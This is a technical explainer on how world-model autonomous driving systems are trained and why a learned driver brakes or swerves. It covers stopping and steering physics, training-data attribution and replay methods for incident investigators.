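# Tracing a learned driver's choice to brake or swerve back to its training

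## How a world-model driver is trained and how it chooses a manoeuvre

In research on self-driving cars, a world model is a neural network that predicts how the scene will change, given what the car does. A world-model driver is a system that learned to drive inside such a model, or that plans with one on the road. Its manoeuvres depend on many millions of numerical weights, which training gradually adjusts. Engineers do not write rules for the manoeuvres, so nobody can look up the reason for one in the code.

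Suppose a car with such a driver is travelling at 60 km/h when an obstacle appears 20 m ahead, and the lane on the left is free. The car will cover the 20 m in 1.2 seconds, which leaves time for one manoeuvre, either braking hard in its own lane or swerving left. An investigator then has to explain why the car did one rather than the other. The investigator can point to a physical quantity, such as the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle or the room in the left lane. Another kind of explanation points to training experience, meaning the recorded drives, simulated emergencies or penalties without which the car would have done something else.

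### Encoder, dynamics model and policy

The encoder turns sensor data into the latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises the current scene. The dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The policy turns the current situation into steering, throttle and braking, or into a planned trajectory. The encoder and the dynamics model together make up the world model, which *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) defines as a network that compresses observations into a compact latent state and rolls that state forward under hypothetical actions.

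The latent state need not have separate entries for speed and distance. Training determines what its numbers represent, and they can leave out or distort things that matter. For this reason, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses different symbols for the state of the world and the state that a model represents.

Li, Jia and colleagues, in *Think2Drive*, give the equations for a complete driver. At each time step *t*, with *x* for the observation and *a* for the action, the system computes:

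- a memory of what came before: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- a code for the current scene: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- a guess at that code without the observation: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- an action: aₜ ~ π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The latent state is the pair (hₜ, zₜ). The world model also predicts the reward and whether the drive ends at this step, for instance in a crash. It is trained to reconstruct the recorded input, predict the recorded rewards and endings, and make guesses ẑ close to the codes z. Once the guesses are good enough, the system can run for a while without observations. At each step, it uses ẑ in place of z, and the policy chooses an action. This produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of predicted future states used for training or planning.

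### Three ways to use the world model

Think2Drive belongs to the Dreamer family of reinforcement-learning methods, in which a policy tries actions, collects rewards and penalties, and practises in imagined rollouts. Each rollout begins at a recorded moment and runs for 15 steps. A separate network, the critic, estimates the reward expected after the rollout ends, and training adjusts the policy's weights to favour actions that led to higher totals. At ten decisions a second, the rate in one of the paper's examples, 15 steps cover 1.5 seconds, which is just long enough for the running example from first sight to impact.

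The world model simulates possible futures only during training. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes the finished policy as a reactive agent that picks its actions from current observations. So when the car is 20 m from the obstacle, it does not predict the results of braking and swerving and compare them. Any such comparison took place during training, on other scenes.

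Think2Drive works in CARLA, a driving simulator, and receives the simulator's exact record of lanes, vehicles and traffic lights. *Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to camera images by first training a world model on the exact record and then training a camera-based one to match it. On Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes with one difficult event each, Raw2Drive scored 60% for emergency braking and 51% for overtaking, compared with 90% and 84% for Think2Drive. The two systems differ in more than their input, but the gap makes misperception an obvious possible cause whenever a camera-based driver picks a strange manoeuvre.

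Other planners keep the world model running in the car and use it to score candidate trajectories. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called WoTE. It starts with 256 typical trajectories, which the team obtained by clustering human drives, and adjusts them to the scene. For each trajectory, it predicts the scene two and four seconds ahead as a coarse map from above. A reward network scores each predicted future, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest score. The whole process takes 18.7 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor. The predictions help modestly. On NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real driving, the trajectory predictor alone scored 81.0, evaluating candidates on the present scene alone raised the score to 83.2, and adding the predicted futures raised it to 85.6.

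WoTE gives an investigator one predicted future for the braking trajectory and another for the swerve, but newer scorers may not. *ManeuverFlow* (2026) criticises separate rollouts because each candidate needs its own computation. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) drops them and has all candidates draw on one shared memory of the scene. That method still scores the swerve, but it doesn't produce a separate predicted future for it that an investigator could inspect.

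A third design trains the policy inside a generated video. Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai (2025) describe it in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, and they deployed the resulting policy in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Their world model generates camera images one after another in response to the policy's moves. The version used in most of their experiments learned from 400,000 one-minute segments of human driving. The world model also receives images and positions from a few seconds later in the recorded drive, and uses them to compute a path that brings the car back to where the human driver ended up. The policy learns to copy that path, without any reward.

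A policy that had only imitated the recordings passed 5 of 24 simulated lane-centring tests, while the policy trained in the video simulator passed all 24, even though it matched recorded trajectories slightly less well (an average error of 0.394 against 0.361). The simulator-trained policy then steered on real roads in 40,026 trips. A conventional cruise controller with radar handled speed, so a brake command would not have come from the learned policy.

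*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes how the carmaker took an end-to-end driving policy and trained it further by reinforcement learning in scenes generated by a world model. Xiaomi reports a lower collision rate than that of an end-to-end baseline, but the company made this comparison itself, in simulation.

### The routes by which experience enters

The world model learns how traffic moves from logs of human driving, and a policy trained by imitation copies the actions in them. WoTE uses these logs in its 256 starting trajectories, in the training that adjusts those trajectories, and in a reward for resembling the human driver. *SimWAM* (2026) points out that imitation limits learning to demonstrated behaviour, and emergencies like the running case are rare in ordinary logs.

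General video pretraining shapes the encoder. In *HanoiWorld*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add a recurrent memory and a small policy to V-JEPA 2, a network trained on large amounts of video, and test the result in a simple highway simulator. comma.ai likewise took its image encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Wu and colleagues note that video often doesn't show the actions behind a movement or the underlying physical state. An encoder can learn from video what a skidding car looks like, but little about what a given brake pressure does to the car being driven.

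Simulated emergencies supply what the logs lack, and in Think2Drive they shape both the world model and the policy. Li and colleagues generated 1,600 short routes, 40 for each of 39 kinds of difficult event and 40 without any. Half of the training samples came from the moments when a drive ended, often badly. The policy had to learn to keep its distance in case the car ahead braked suddenly, but also to push in when merging into fast traffic. It tended to get stuck in the cautious habit, so the team reset all its weights halfway through training and kept the world model. Experience from before the reset could therefore influence the final policy only through the world model and the stored records. Think2Drive succeeded in every hard-braking test, in 81% of those where it had to change lanes around an accident, and in 61% of those where the way round led through oncoming traffic.

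The policy and the critic learn from imagined rollouts, so they also learn the world model's mistakes. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) keeps its rollouts short and mixes them with experience from the driving environment, a simulator, to limit the damage from errors that build up step by step. *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains its policy in the latent states of a video generator and restricts what the policy may try. It keeps only candidate trajectories that end within 10 m lengthwise, 5 m sideways and 20 degrees of the human driver's, because the world model becomes unreliable further out.

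That filter can exclude emergency stops. A human driver who holds 60 km/h for the four seconds of a trajectory covers about 67 m. A car that stops within 20 m ends about 47 m short of that, so the filter discards its trajectory, though a lane change to the left can pass. DreamerAD's reward network must therefore learn the value of a full stop mainly from scenes in which the human driver also slowed sharply.

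Rewards and penalties decide which of the imagined or simulated outcomes count as good. Think2Drive adds up four terms:

r = r(speed) + α₁ r(travel) + α₂ p(deviation) + α₃ c(steer)

The speed term depends on the distance to other objects and on their type, and the travel term rewards progress along the route. The remaining two penalise distance from the lane centre and abrupt changes of steering. *CaRL* (2025), which re-implemented the system, gave the four terms weights of 1, 1, 2 and 0.5. Even a successful swerve therefore incurs penalties under the last two terms, while a stop loses reward for progress. DreamerAD combines eight terms through logarithms, so a near-certain collision pushes the total towards minus infinity regardless of the other terms. WoTE's reward network learns to predict grades from a traffic simulator with a rule-based evaluator. *ProDrive* (2026) trains its scorer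 on the same mixture of simulator grades and likeness to a human driver.

### From camera frames to a command

Suppose the car in the running case has a driver like Raw2Drive. Its cameras and motion sensors deliver new readings, and the encoder turns the images into a grid of features, as if seen from above. The recurrent part combines this grid with the previous latent state and the previous action to produce a new latent state. According to Yang and colleagues, one part of this state mainly predicts the car's own motion, while the other, random part predicts what other road users will do, including sudden braking. When they left the random part out of the training that aligns the two world models, the driving score on ten test routes fell from 83.5 to 38.3. The random part therefore matters for driving, but we can't tell from this test what its numbers represent. The policy passes the latent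 state through its layers and outputs a probability for each available command. The car carries out one of these commands, and the cycle repeats about a tenth of a second later.

A driver's choice of manoeuvre depends partly on which commands it has available. Think2Drive chooses from 30 fixed combinations of throttle, steering and brake. *InDRiVE* (2025) trained a world-model driver with the brake fixed at zero. That driver can slow down only by coasting, so its action list is enough to explain why it failed to brake.

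In WoTE the same moment ends in a sum. The reward network predicts six numbers between 0 and 1 for each candidate trajectory, and Li and colleagues combine them with fixed weights:

score = 0.1 ln(human-likeness) + 0.5 ln(no collision) + 0.5 ln(drivable area) + ln(5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress)

(The paper prints a minus sign in front of the whole sum, which would make the lowest value the best one. Without it the highest score wins, as the paper's text describes.) With invented numbers for the running case, the contest might look like this:

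| Candidate | Human-likeness | No collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Steer left | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Steer left, lane misjudged | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

The car steers left. But if the network mistakes the free lane for a surface the car may not drive on, as in the last row, swerving scores lower than braking and the car brakes, even though its speed and distance from the obstacle are the same.

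Neither driver contains a written rule such as "brake below 50 km/h". The rules people did write are in the collision check of the simulator that graded the training trajectories, the weights in the score, and the list of commands. If the car does brake below some speed and swerve above it, that threshold is a by-product of all the learned weights together, and it may differ on a wet road or when the obstacle is a lorry.

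## Why the choice does not point to one rule or one training scenario

Researchers do not yet seem to have traced a world-model driver's choice to brake or steer back to a single rule, such as braking when the car can stop in time, or to a dozen particular training clips. The closest work, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), measures how a driving model's prediction and planning improve as its dataset grows, but does not tie a single manoeuvre to particular scenes. Five obstacles make this difficult, though most of the evidence for them comes from systems simpler than a world-model driver.

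The brake-steer margin expresses the choice as one number. It is the driver's score for its best braking option minus its score for its best steering option in the same situation. If the margin is positive, the car brakes. In the invented WoTE example above, the margin was 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98, so the car steered.

### Every example changes the same weights

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. In its simplest form, after *T* steps:

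w(T) = w(0) − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Here w is the weights, η is the step size, and each g is a gradient, the direction in which the error on that step's examples rises fastest. The sum can't be divided into one share per clip, because each gradient depends on the weights at that moment, which all the earlier examples helped to set. Removing a clip from step 10 therefore changes every later term too.

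There are also many terms. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on up to 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's driving data, recorded at ten frames a second, or about 295 million frames. A clip of a car driving slowly through a village changes the same weights as a clip of an emergency stop.

Many clips also push the choice in the same direction. Suppose the margin in the running case is +0.3, and 1,000 similar clips of hard stops each contributed 0.001 to it. If any one clip is removed, the margin falls to 0.299 and the car still brakes, but if all 1,000 are removed, it falls to −0.7 and the car swerves. A test that removes one clip at a time would therefore find that no single clip changed the choice, even though together they did.

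In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) found redundancy on this scale. They trained TransFuser++, a planner without a world model, to copy a rule-based expert in the CARLA simulator. When they discarded 49% of the frames and trained for twice as many passes through the rest, the score on hidden test routes rose from 5.2 to 5.6. They discarded only frames in which the expert's target speed and path hardly changed, so discarding a random half might have worked less well. But neighbouring frames look alike in any driving log, so a world-model driver trained on such logs should have the same problem.

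### A clip can act through emergencies that nobody recorded

In a driver like Think2Drive, a recorded drive influences the policy through rollouts that the world model generates. Suppose one log shows a lorry stopping abruptly while the left lane is full, and another shows an ordinary lane change on an empty road. The world model might combine them into a rollout with a stopped lorry 20 m ahead and a free lane beside it, and the policy might learn to swerve in that situation. An investigator who searches the logs for a scene like the incident will find none, although both logs contributed.

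Networks can combine events in this way, at least in simple worlds. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained video generators on clips from two-dimensional physics simulators. In one experiment, half the training clips showed two balls colliding and the other half showed a ball bouncing off a wall. The generator correctly continued a scene in which two balls collided near a wall and one then rebounded off it.

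The results depended on how many combinations the generator was trained on. In a harder test, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object. Human judges found 67% of the videos of unfamiliar combinations abnormal when the generator had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. A generated emergency can therefore be wrong because the logs lacked variety in scenes that have little to do with emergencies.

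This obstacle does not arise for a planner that only copies recorded drives. In WoTE it takes another form, because the logs also affect the future scenes the car predicts while driving. If the policy trained in imagination, an influence estimate has to trace the clip's effect through the world model and the rollouts, using a formula given later.

### Emergencies are rare, so ordinary driving may settle the choice

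Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of unusual and difficult driving scenes, shows how rare such scenes are. An automated search of driving logs kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the data, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03%. This share includes intricate junctions and scenes that are hard for the cameras to interpret, so hard braking and swerving must be rarer still. At the same rate, NVIDIA's 400,000 km would contain about 120 km of unusual and difficult scenes.

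NVIDIA's dataset is 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. Naumann and colleagues have no category for emergency manoeuvres. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts even ordinary overtaking and lane changing as rare events, measured against the widely used nuScenes dataset.

When training hardly covers a situation, the scores there depend on weights learned from other situations. Cars stop behind queues and at red lights all the time, but they almost never swerve out of their lane within a second at 60 km/h. Thousands of gentle stops could have raised the braking score whenever something large is ahead, including in the running case. Ordinary traffic would then explain the braking, and a search for similar emergencies in the training data would miss it.

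Individual rare clips can still strongly affect what a driver learns. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* cites earlier work in which adding rare scenarios helped a driver more than adding random ones. The rarity of emergencies is also a less serious obstacle for a driver like Think2Drive, which practised many simulated emergencies, than for one that learns mainly from road logs.

A second gap in the logs is that they record only one action and its result at each moment. If the human braked, the log doesn't show what a swerve from the same position would have done, and few logs contain a near-identical scene in which somebody swerved. More driving would not easily close this gap. The world model has to fill in the missing result from other scenes.

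In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) measured how well a world model does this in simulated robot manipulation. They retrained only the dynamics model of TD-MPC2, a published model, to produce three versions, each trained on 100,000 interactions. The first version learned from an expert's successful demonstrations, the second from the same kind of demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, and the third from a uniform grid over the workspace.

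For the test, they reset the simulator to the same state twice, changed the first action slightly the second time, and compared the true change in outcome, Δ, with the predicted change, Δ̂:

error = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

An error of 0 is perfect. A model that ignores the changed action gets 1, and anything above 1 is worse than ignoring it. The table gives the errors for action changes of size 0.2.

| Task and prediction length | Demonstrations | Demonstrations with noise | Uniform grid |
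|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube, 1 step | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| Push a cube, 5 steps | 0.72 | 0.62 | 2.28 |
| Push a cube, 10 steps | 0.97 | 1.31 | 3.65 |
| Insert a peg, 1 step | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Insert a peg, 5 steps | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| Insert a peg, 10 steps | 2.23 | 1.43 | 1.98 |

Gaggar and colleagues report an advantage for the noisy data of about 16% for pushing and 48% for the peg, though the five-step values in the table work out to 14% and 46%. For pushing, the advantage reverses at one step and at ten, so noisy data does not always help. The one-step peg result is the most useful for an investigator because it shows a difference that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. The two versions trained on demonstrations each predicted the next state with an error of 0.025, but they differed clearly in how well they predicted the effect of a changed action.

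A planner that uses a driving world model trained on human logs can choose for much the same reason as the version trained on demonstrations alone. Suppose the model predicts nearly the same future for braking and swerving, and a planner like WoTE gives both options equal scores for collision, drivable area, comfort and other criteria, so that they differ only in human-likeness. With the invented values used earlier, 0.02 for braking and 0.005 for swerving, the margin in favor of braking is 0.1 × ln(0.02 / 0.005) = +0.14. The car then brakes because people usually brake, even though the planner seems to have compared two futures.

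The problem also occurs in larger models. According to *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), video world models for robots often produce plausible videos that ignore small differences between actions. Its method adds known noise to a robot's actions and trains the world model to reproduce the effect of that noise. On one real robot arm, this raised the correlation between success rates in the world model and in reality from 0.47 to 0.79. A carmaker could do something similar in a simulator or on a test track, but could hardly do it with emergency manoeuvres in public traffic.

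### A physical rule and a copied habit can agree on every recorded case

A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes with deceleration *a* needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), with a deceleration of 8 m/s² on a dry road, that distance is 17.4 m. The car in the running case can therefore just stop within 20 m if the brakes take effect almost immediately. A driver that had learned the rule "brake if you can stop in time, otherwise steer" would brake, and so would one that had picked up the habit "below 70 km/h, brake" from logs in which people mostly did that.

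On a wet road with 5 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 27.8 m. The rule now favours steering, while the habit still favours braking. If the logs contain no wet emergencies, both fit the data perfectly and the training error gives no reason to prefer one. (An investigator can separate them by replaying the incident with the speed and the grip changed, which the next section takes up.)

Whether networks tend towards the rule or the habit is partly an empirical question, which Kang and colleagues tested in a study first posted in November 2024. They used a simulator whose physical laws they knew. It showed plain shapes in uniform motion, in collisions and in free flight, and the video generators had to continue each video from its first few frames. The study's project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, gives results for several model sizes and for 30,000 to 3 million training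 videos. For uniform motion at familiar speeds, the error in the ball's velocity fell from 0.022 to 0.012 as data and model grew, close to the measurement's own error of 0.010, but scaling up did not help at unfamiliar speeds.

Kang and colleagues concluded that the generators imitated the closest training example. A generator trained only on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4.0 tended to speed up a slower ball. When the training set also included mirrored videos, a slow ball moving right would sometimes turn round and move left. They also concluded that colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and then shape. For example, a generator trained on slow red balls and fast blue ones made slow blue balls go much too fast.

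If a driving world model worked like this, the colour of the obstacle could affect how fast it seems to approach. But in the same experiments, the generators accurately handled collisions at unseen pairs of speeds as long as the training data surrounded those pairs, even when the gap was large. The running case probably lies outside the range that the training data surrounds, because logs contain plenty of cars at 60 km/h and plenty of cars 20 m behind a stationary obstacle, but very few that are both.

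Later work makes the contrast between rule and imitation less clear. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that predicted planetary orbits well. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces and fitted equations to its predictions, they got a different law of gravitation for each sample.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) then showed that one design choice, how many past positions a transformer sees, could change what it learned. The study used probes, small models trained to read a named quantity from a network's internal numbers. When the transformer saw only a planet's last two positions, a probe could read the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When it saw the last hundred, the force was harder to read (about 0.9), but a probe could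 read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The second network had in effect fitted a curve, yet it predicted the orbits better, so good predictions are weak evidence that a network uses the underlying law.

Video generators may also contain more physics than their videos suggest. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran real and simulated videos backwards through three large generators and probed the internal states. For the best generator, the probes distinguished physically possible videos from impossible ones 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On Kang and colleagues' videos of thrown balls, the probes recovered the starting velocity with R² between 0.88 and nearly 1. Esmati and colleagues warn that a successful probe doesn't show that the generator represents a physical law. Disturbing the layers that were easiest to read also didn't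 do the most damage to the generated videos. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even the best current models still frequently generate videos that violate physics.

Although none of these systems drives a car, they make it reasonable to expect that speed and distance will be readable from a world-model driver's latent state, while its choice of manoeuvre still follows familiar cases.

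Learning by imitation adds shortcuts that are neither physical rules nor sensible habits. In an old example called causal confusion, the network comes to depend on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on the action's cause. A car that has been braking for half a second will usually brake for the next half-second, so a network that sees the car's past motion can copy most braking correctly without detecting any obstacle. In the running case, the car has not started to brake, so such a network might drive on.

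Naumann and colleagues left past motion out of their planner's input because it can outweigh every other input in predicting what comes next. They still included the current acceleration, which also shows when a driver has begun to brake. The latent state of a world-model driver such as Think2Drive includes the previous action, so it could also learn to brake only when it is already braking. Its training discourages this, because a policy that does so crashes during training and loses reward.

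Zimmerlin and colleagues found subtler effects of this kind in CARLA. Their rule-based expert had access to the simulator's records, and by default it slowed down for pedestrians still hidden behind parked cars. The data used to train the planner therefore included braking with no visible reason. When the team changed the expert to brake later and more sharply, about 4 m in front of a visible pedestrian, planners trained on its drives hit roughly a quarter as many pedestrians, while the expert's own collision rate stayed the same. The best explanation for one of these planners failing to brake would be the timing of the expert's braking across all the pedestrian scenes, rather than any single scene.

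Another effect came from a routine correction for unbalanced data. "Braking" was the most common speed class, so the usual weighting scheme reduced its importance in training. But the class mixed long waits at red lights with short, critical stops for pedestrians. Removing the weights raised the average driving score from 82 to 85. Zimmerlin and colleagues think the weights had made it easy for the planner to ignore short braking phases. If they are right, the cause of a missed emergency stop would be a number in the training code, and searching the clips would not reveal it.

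Swerving had a similar problem. When the planner had to use the opposite lane to pass road works, it often pulled out correctly and then stayed in that lane. It planned to return only while the traffic cones were in the camera's view, although the laser scanner still detected them afterwards.

### Equally good training runs can differ in an emergency

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. For a driver trained in imagination, there is more randomness, because the world model samples its rollouts and the policy samples its actions. On ordinary roads, the two resulting drivers behave similarly because the data constrain them. In the running case, few examples apply, so one run might produce a car with a margin of +0.1, which brakes, and the other a car with a margin of −0.1, which swerves.

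Average scores can hide differences between training runs in how a planner handles one type of scenario. Zimmerlin and colleagues trained their basic planner three times with different random seeds, and the driving score was 85, with a spread across runs that rounded to zero. Each type of scenario made up less than 4% of the result, because the test had 400 short routes and at most 15 of each type. One planner could therefore be clearly worse than another at stopping for obstacles but make up for it at junctions and get the same average. They did not report whether this happened.

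The investigator therefore has to decide whether to explain the behaviour of the particular set of weights in the car from the incident, or of systems trained this way in general. A group of clips may have made that car more likely to brake, but the same system trained on the same clips with another seed may still swerve.

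## Replaying the incident and testing what the choice depended on

To explain why a particular car braked, an investigator first has to replay the incident through its software. This requires the original sensor data, the same weights and the same software version, including the code that crops and scales the camera images. For a driver with a memory, such as Think2Drive or Raw2Drive, the replay must also either start well before the obstacle appears or load a latent state that the car saved.

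Chance also affects the choice, because a driver like Think2Drive samples its scene codes and its actions. If the car logged its random seed, a replay can repeat the same draws. Otherwise, the investigator can run the replay 1,000 times and count how often the car brakes or swerves. If it brakes in 620 runs and swerves in 380, the choice was partly luck, and the investigator still has to explain why braking was more likely. Either way, the investigator should check that the unedited replay reproduces the recorded behaviour before editing it.

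Recorded images are valid only until the first changed command. After that, they show what a car that braked would see, not a car that swerved, so the investigator needs a closed-loop simulator. Exact repetition is hard even in a simulator. In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) reran routes in CARLA from the start, with the same map, traffic settings and seed, and compared the reruns with the originals just before the point of interest. For each quantity, such as position or speed, they set a tolerance that 99% of their training groups met. In the test data, 1,078 of 1,140 reruns (94.6%) stayed within the tolerances, short of their 98% target. An investigator should therefore save the simulator's complete state at the decision, where the simulator allows it, and also rerun the unedited scene several times to see how much the result varies without any edits.

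### The moment of commitment and the question to ask

Once the car is braking, it may keep braking partly because it has already started, so the investigator needs to explain an earlier decision. To find when the car made that decision, the investigator can replay the incident many times, switching at a different moment each time to an altered scene, such as one in which the left lane is full. The car committed to braking at about the last moment when the switch still changes the manoeuvre.

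In the running case, this search covers very little time. Based on the distances worked out below, the car can stop short of the obstacle only if it brakes within 0.16 seconds of the obstacle appearing, and can steer clear only if it swerves within 0.31 seconds. The car makes ten decisions a second, so both options are available only at the first two decisions.

The investigator also has to specify which alternative the car didn't take. Here the question is why the driver braked at this decision rather than steering into the left lane, so the answer has to be something that affects the two options differently. It could be the grip of the road, a penalty for leaving the lane, or a large number of stops in the demonstrations the driver learned to copy. The obstacle explains why the car didn't drive on, but it was just as much a reason to swerve as to brake.

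### Computing the brake-steer margin

Think2Drive's policy gives a probability to each of its 30 commands, and their logarithms can serve as scores:

margin = max ln π(brake command | h, z) − max ln π(steer command | h, z)

Each maximum is over all commands of that kind. If the most probable braking command has a probability of 0.15 and the most probable steering command has a probability of 0.30, the margin is ln(0.15 / 0.30) = −0.69.

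Summing the probabilities for each manoeuvre can mislead when one manoeuvre has several similar commands. Suppose three strengths of braking each have a probability of 0.15, and steering has a probability of 0.30. A policy that always takes the most likely command will steer, but one that samples will brake with a probability of 0.45, and the margin computed from the sums is +0.41 in favour of braking. The investigator has to know how the car picks its command, and should report both versions if they disagree.

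A single command also lasts only a tenth of a second, and light braking can be the start of a swerve. The margin at the moment of commitment should therefore be checked against the manoeuvre that follows in closed loop.

For a planner that scores trajectories, the investigator first labels the candidates. A simple rule is to count a trajectory as steering if it leaves the lane, and as braking if it slows down hard and stays in the lane. With the labels in place, the margin follows directly from the scores. Because WoTE's score is a sum, its margin splits exactly into parts. In the invented example from before, where the car steered with a margin of −0.98, the parts are:

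| Part of the score | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +0.14 |
| No collision | −0.17 |
| Drivable area | +0.02 |
| Time to collision, comfort and progress | −0.96 |

(The parts differ from the total by 0.01 because of rounding.) Nearly all of the preference for steering comes from the last part, and the predicted risk of a collision contributes little. For such a planner, this arithmetic fully explains how the predictions became a choice, but not why the network predicted those numbers.

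Some drivers produce only one path and no score for the alternatives. If the driver generates its path by random sampling, the investigator can draw many paths and calculate the margin as the natural logarithm of the number of braking paths divided by the number of steering paths. With 40 braking paths and 16 steering paths, the margin is ln(40 / 16) = +0.92.

A reactive driver like Think2Drive chooses on the road without rolling out both manoeuvres in the world model and comparing their predicted rewards. Making that comparison afterwards therefore can't replace measuring the policy's own margin between the two manoeuvres.

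The margin is more useful than a record of which way the car went because it also shows changes too small to flip the choice. If an edit moves the margin from +0.9 to +0.1, the car still brakes, but the edit has removed most of the preference for braking.

### What physics allows

The stopping distance given earlier, v² / (2a), has a counterpart for steering. To get around the obstacle, the car has to move sideways by some distance *w*. With a constant sideways acceleration *b*, it moves ½bt² in time *t*, so it needs √(2w / b) seconds. Meanwhile it keeps going forward at speed *v*:

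steering distance ≈ v · √(2w / b)

Suppose the braking deceleration *a* is again 8 m/s², *b* is 5 m/s² and *w* is 2 m. At 60 km/h, braking takes 17.4 m, as before, and steering takes 14.9 m. Both distances are shorter than the 20 m available, so these formulas don't determine whether the car should brake or steer.

The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the steering distance grows only in proportion to it. Braking therefore needs less distance than steering below v = 2a · √(2w / b), which is 14.3 m/s, or about 51.5 km/h, and more distance above that speed.

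These formulas assume that the controls respond instantly. If the car loses 0.2 seconds to computing and building up brake pressure, it travels 3.3 m before it responds. It can still steer clear of the obstacle, after 18.2 m, but stopping now takes 20.7 m, so if it brakes it hits the obstacle at about 12 km/h.

The steering formula also understates what a swerve needs, because it ends when the car has cleared the obstacle and is still moving left at 4.5 m/s. Straightening out at the same rate takes another 2 m of width. If the car had to finish its sideways movement within the first 2 m, it would need 21.1 m of road, which is more than it has. A stop that is 1 m too long ends in an impact at 14 km/h, whereas a swerve that starts 1 m too late can catch the corner of the obstacle at nearly full speed. So there can be good physical reasons to brake even where steering needs less road.

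Tyres have to share their grip between braking and steering. In the simplest model, the limit is

√(a² + b²) ≤ μg

where *g* is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction. Lowe and Guvenç (2021), in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches*, give values for asphalt-like roads of 0.8 to 1 when dry, 0.7 to 0.8 when wet, 0.2 to 0.5 in loose snow or slush, and 0.05 to 0.3 on ice. A deceleration of 8 m/s² needs a coefficient of about 0.82. By these values, the 5 m/s² assumed earlier for a wet road is pessimistic, since it corresponds to a coefficient of only 0.51.

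If the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² in total and the car uses 5 m/s² of it sideways, 6.2 m/s² is left for braking. In theory, the car could do both at once, clearing the obstacle after 12.4 m and slowing to 40 km/h on the way, which is better than either manoeuvre alone. Real tyres and suspensions don't follow this limit exactly. Still, the driver may have had the option of braking and steering together, and the investigator should check whether the driver's command list or candidate set included it.

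### Mapping where the driver switches

The investigator can now change the scene step by step and record where the margin changes sign. Thirteen speeds from 30 to 90 km/h, five gaps, four sideways distances and three levels of grip make 780 scenes, each of which a simulator can run many times. The investigator can then compare the results with different explanations of the choice. The table gives the speed above which a car would steer if it took whichever manoeuvre needed less road, braked whenever it could stop in time, or habitually braked below 70 km/h.

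| Scene | Shorter manoeuvre | Brake if it can stop | Speed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 20 m gap, 2 m sideways | 51.5 km/h | 64.4 km/h | 70 km/h |
| The same with a 30 m gap | 51.5 km/h | 78.9 km/h | 70 km/h |
| The same with 3 m sideways | 63.1 km/h | 64.4 km/h | 70 km/h |
| The same with half the grip | 36.4 km/h | 45.5 km/h | 70 km/h |

The columns are closest in the third row and furthest apart in the last, so changing the grip is the most informative test. The crossover speed varies with the square root of the grip, so halving both accelerations lowers it from 51.5 to about 36 km/h.

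The running case is poorly suited to this test because, with half the grip, a car at 60 km/h needs 34.7 m to stop and 21.1 m to steer clear, so it hits the obstacle either way. At 45 km/h, both manoeuvres fit into 20 m at either level of grip. A driver that chooses the shorter manoeuvre brakes on the dry road and steers on the slippery one, while the other two drivers brake on both. At 55 km/h, the stopping rule and the habit lead to different choices, because the car can stop on the dry road but not on the slippery one.

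A road with half the grip is more like one covered in slush than one wet from rain. If rain lowers both accelerations by a sixth, the crossover falls only to 47 km/h, and a sweep in steps of 10 km/h could easily miss that change.

Friction is also easy to test badly in a simulator. If the investigator lowers the grip but leaves the road looking dry, a camera-based driver cannot detect the change before it brakes, so its choice will not shift even if it normally takes friction into account. The investigator should therefore vary the road's appearance and its grip separately as well as together. If the choice shifts when only the appearance changes, the driver is responding to how wet the road looks.

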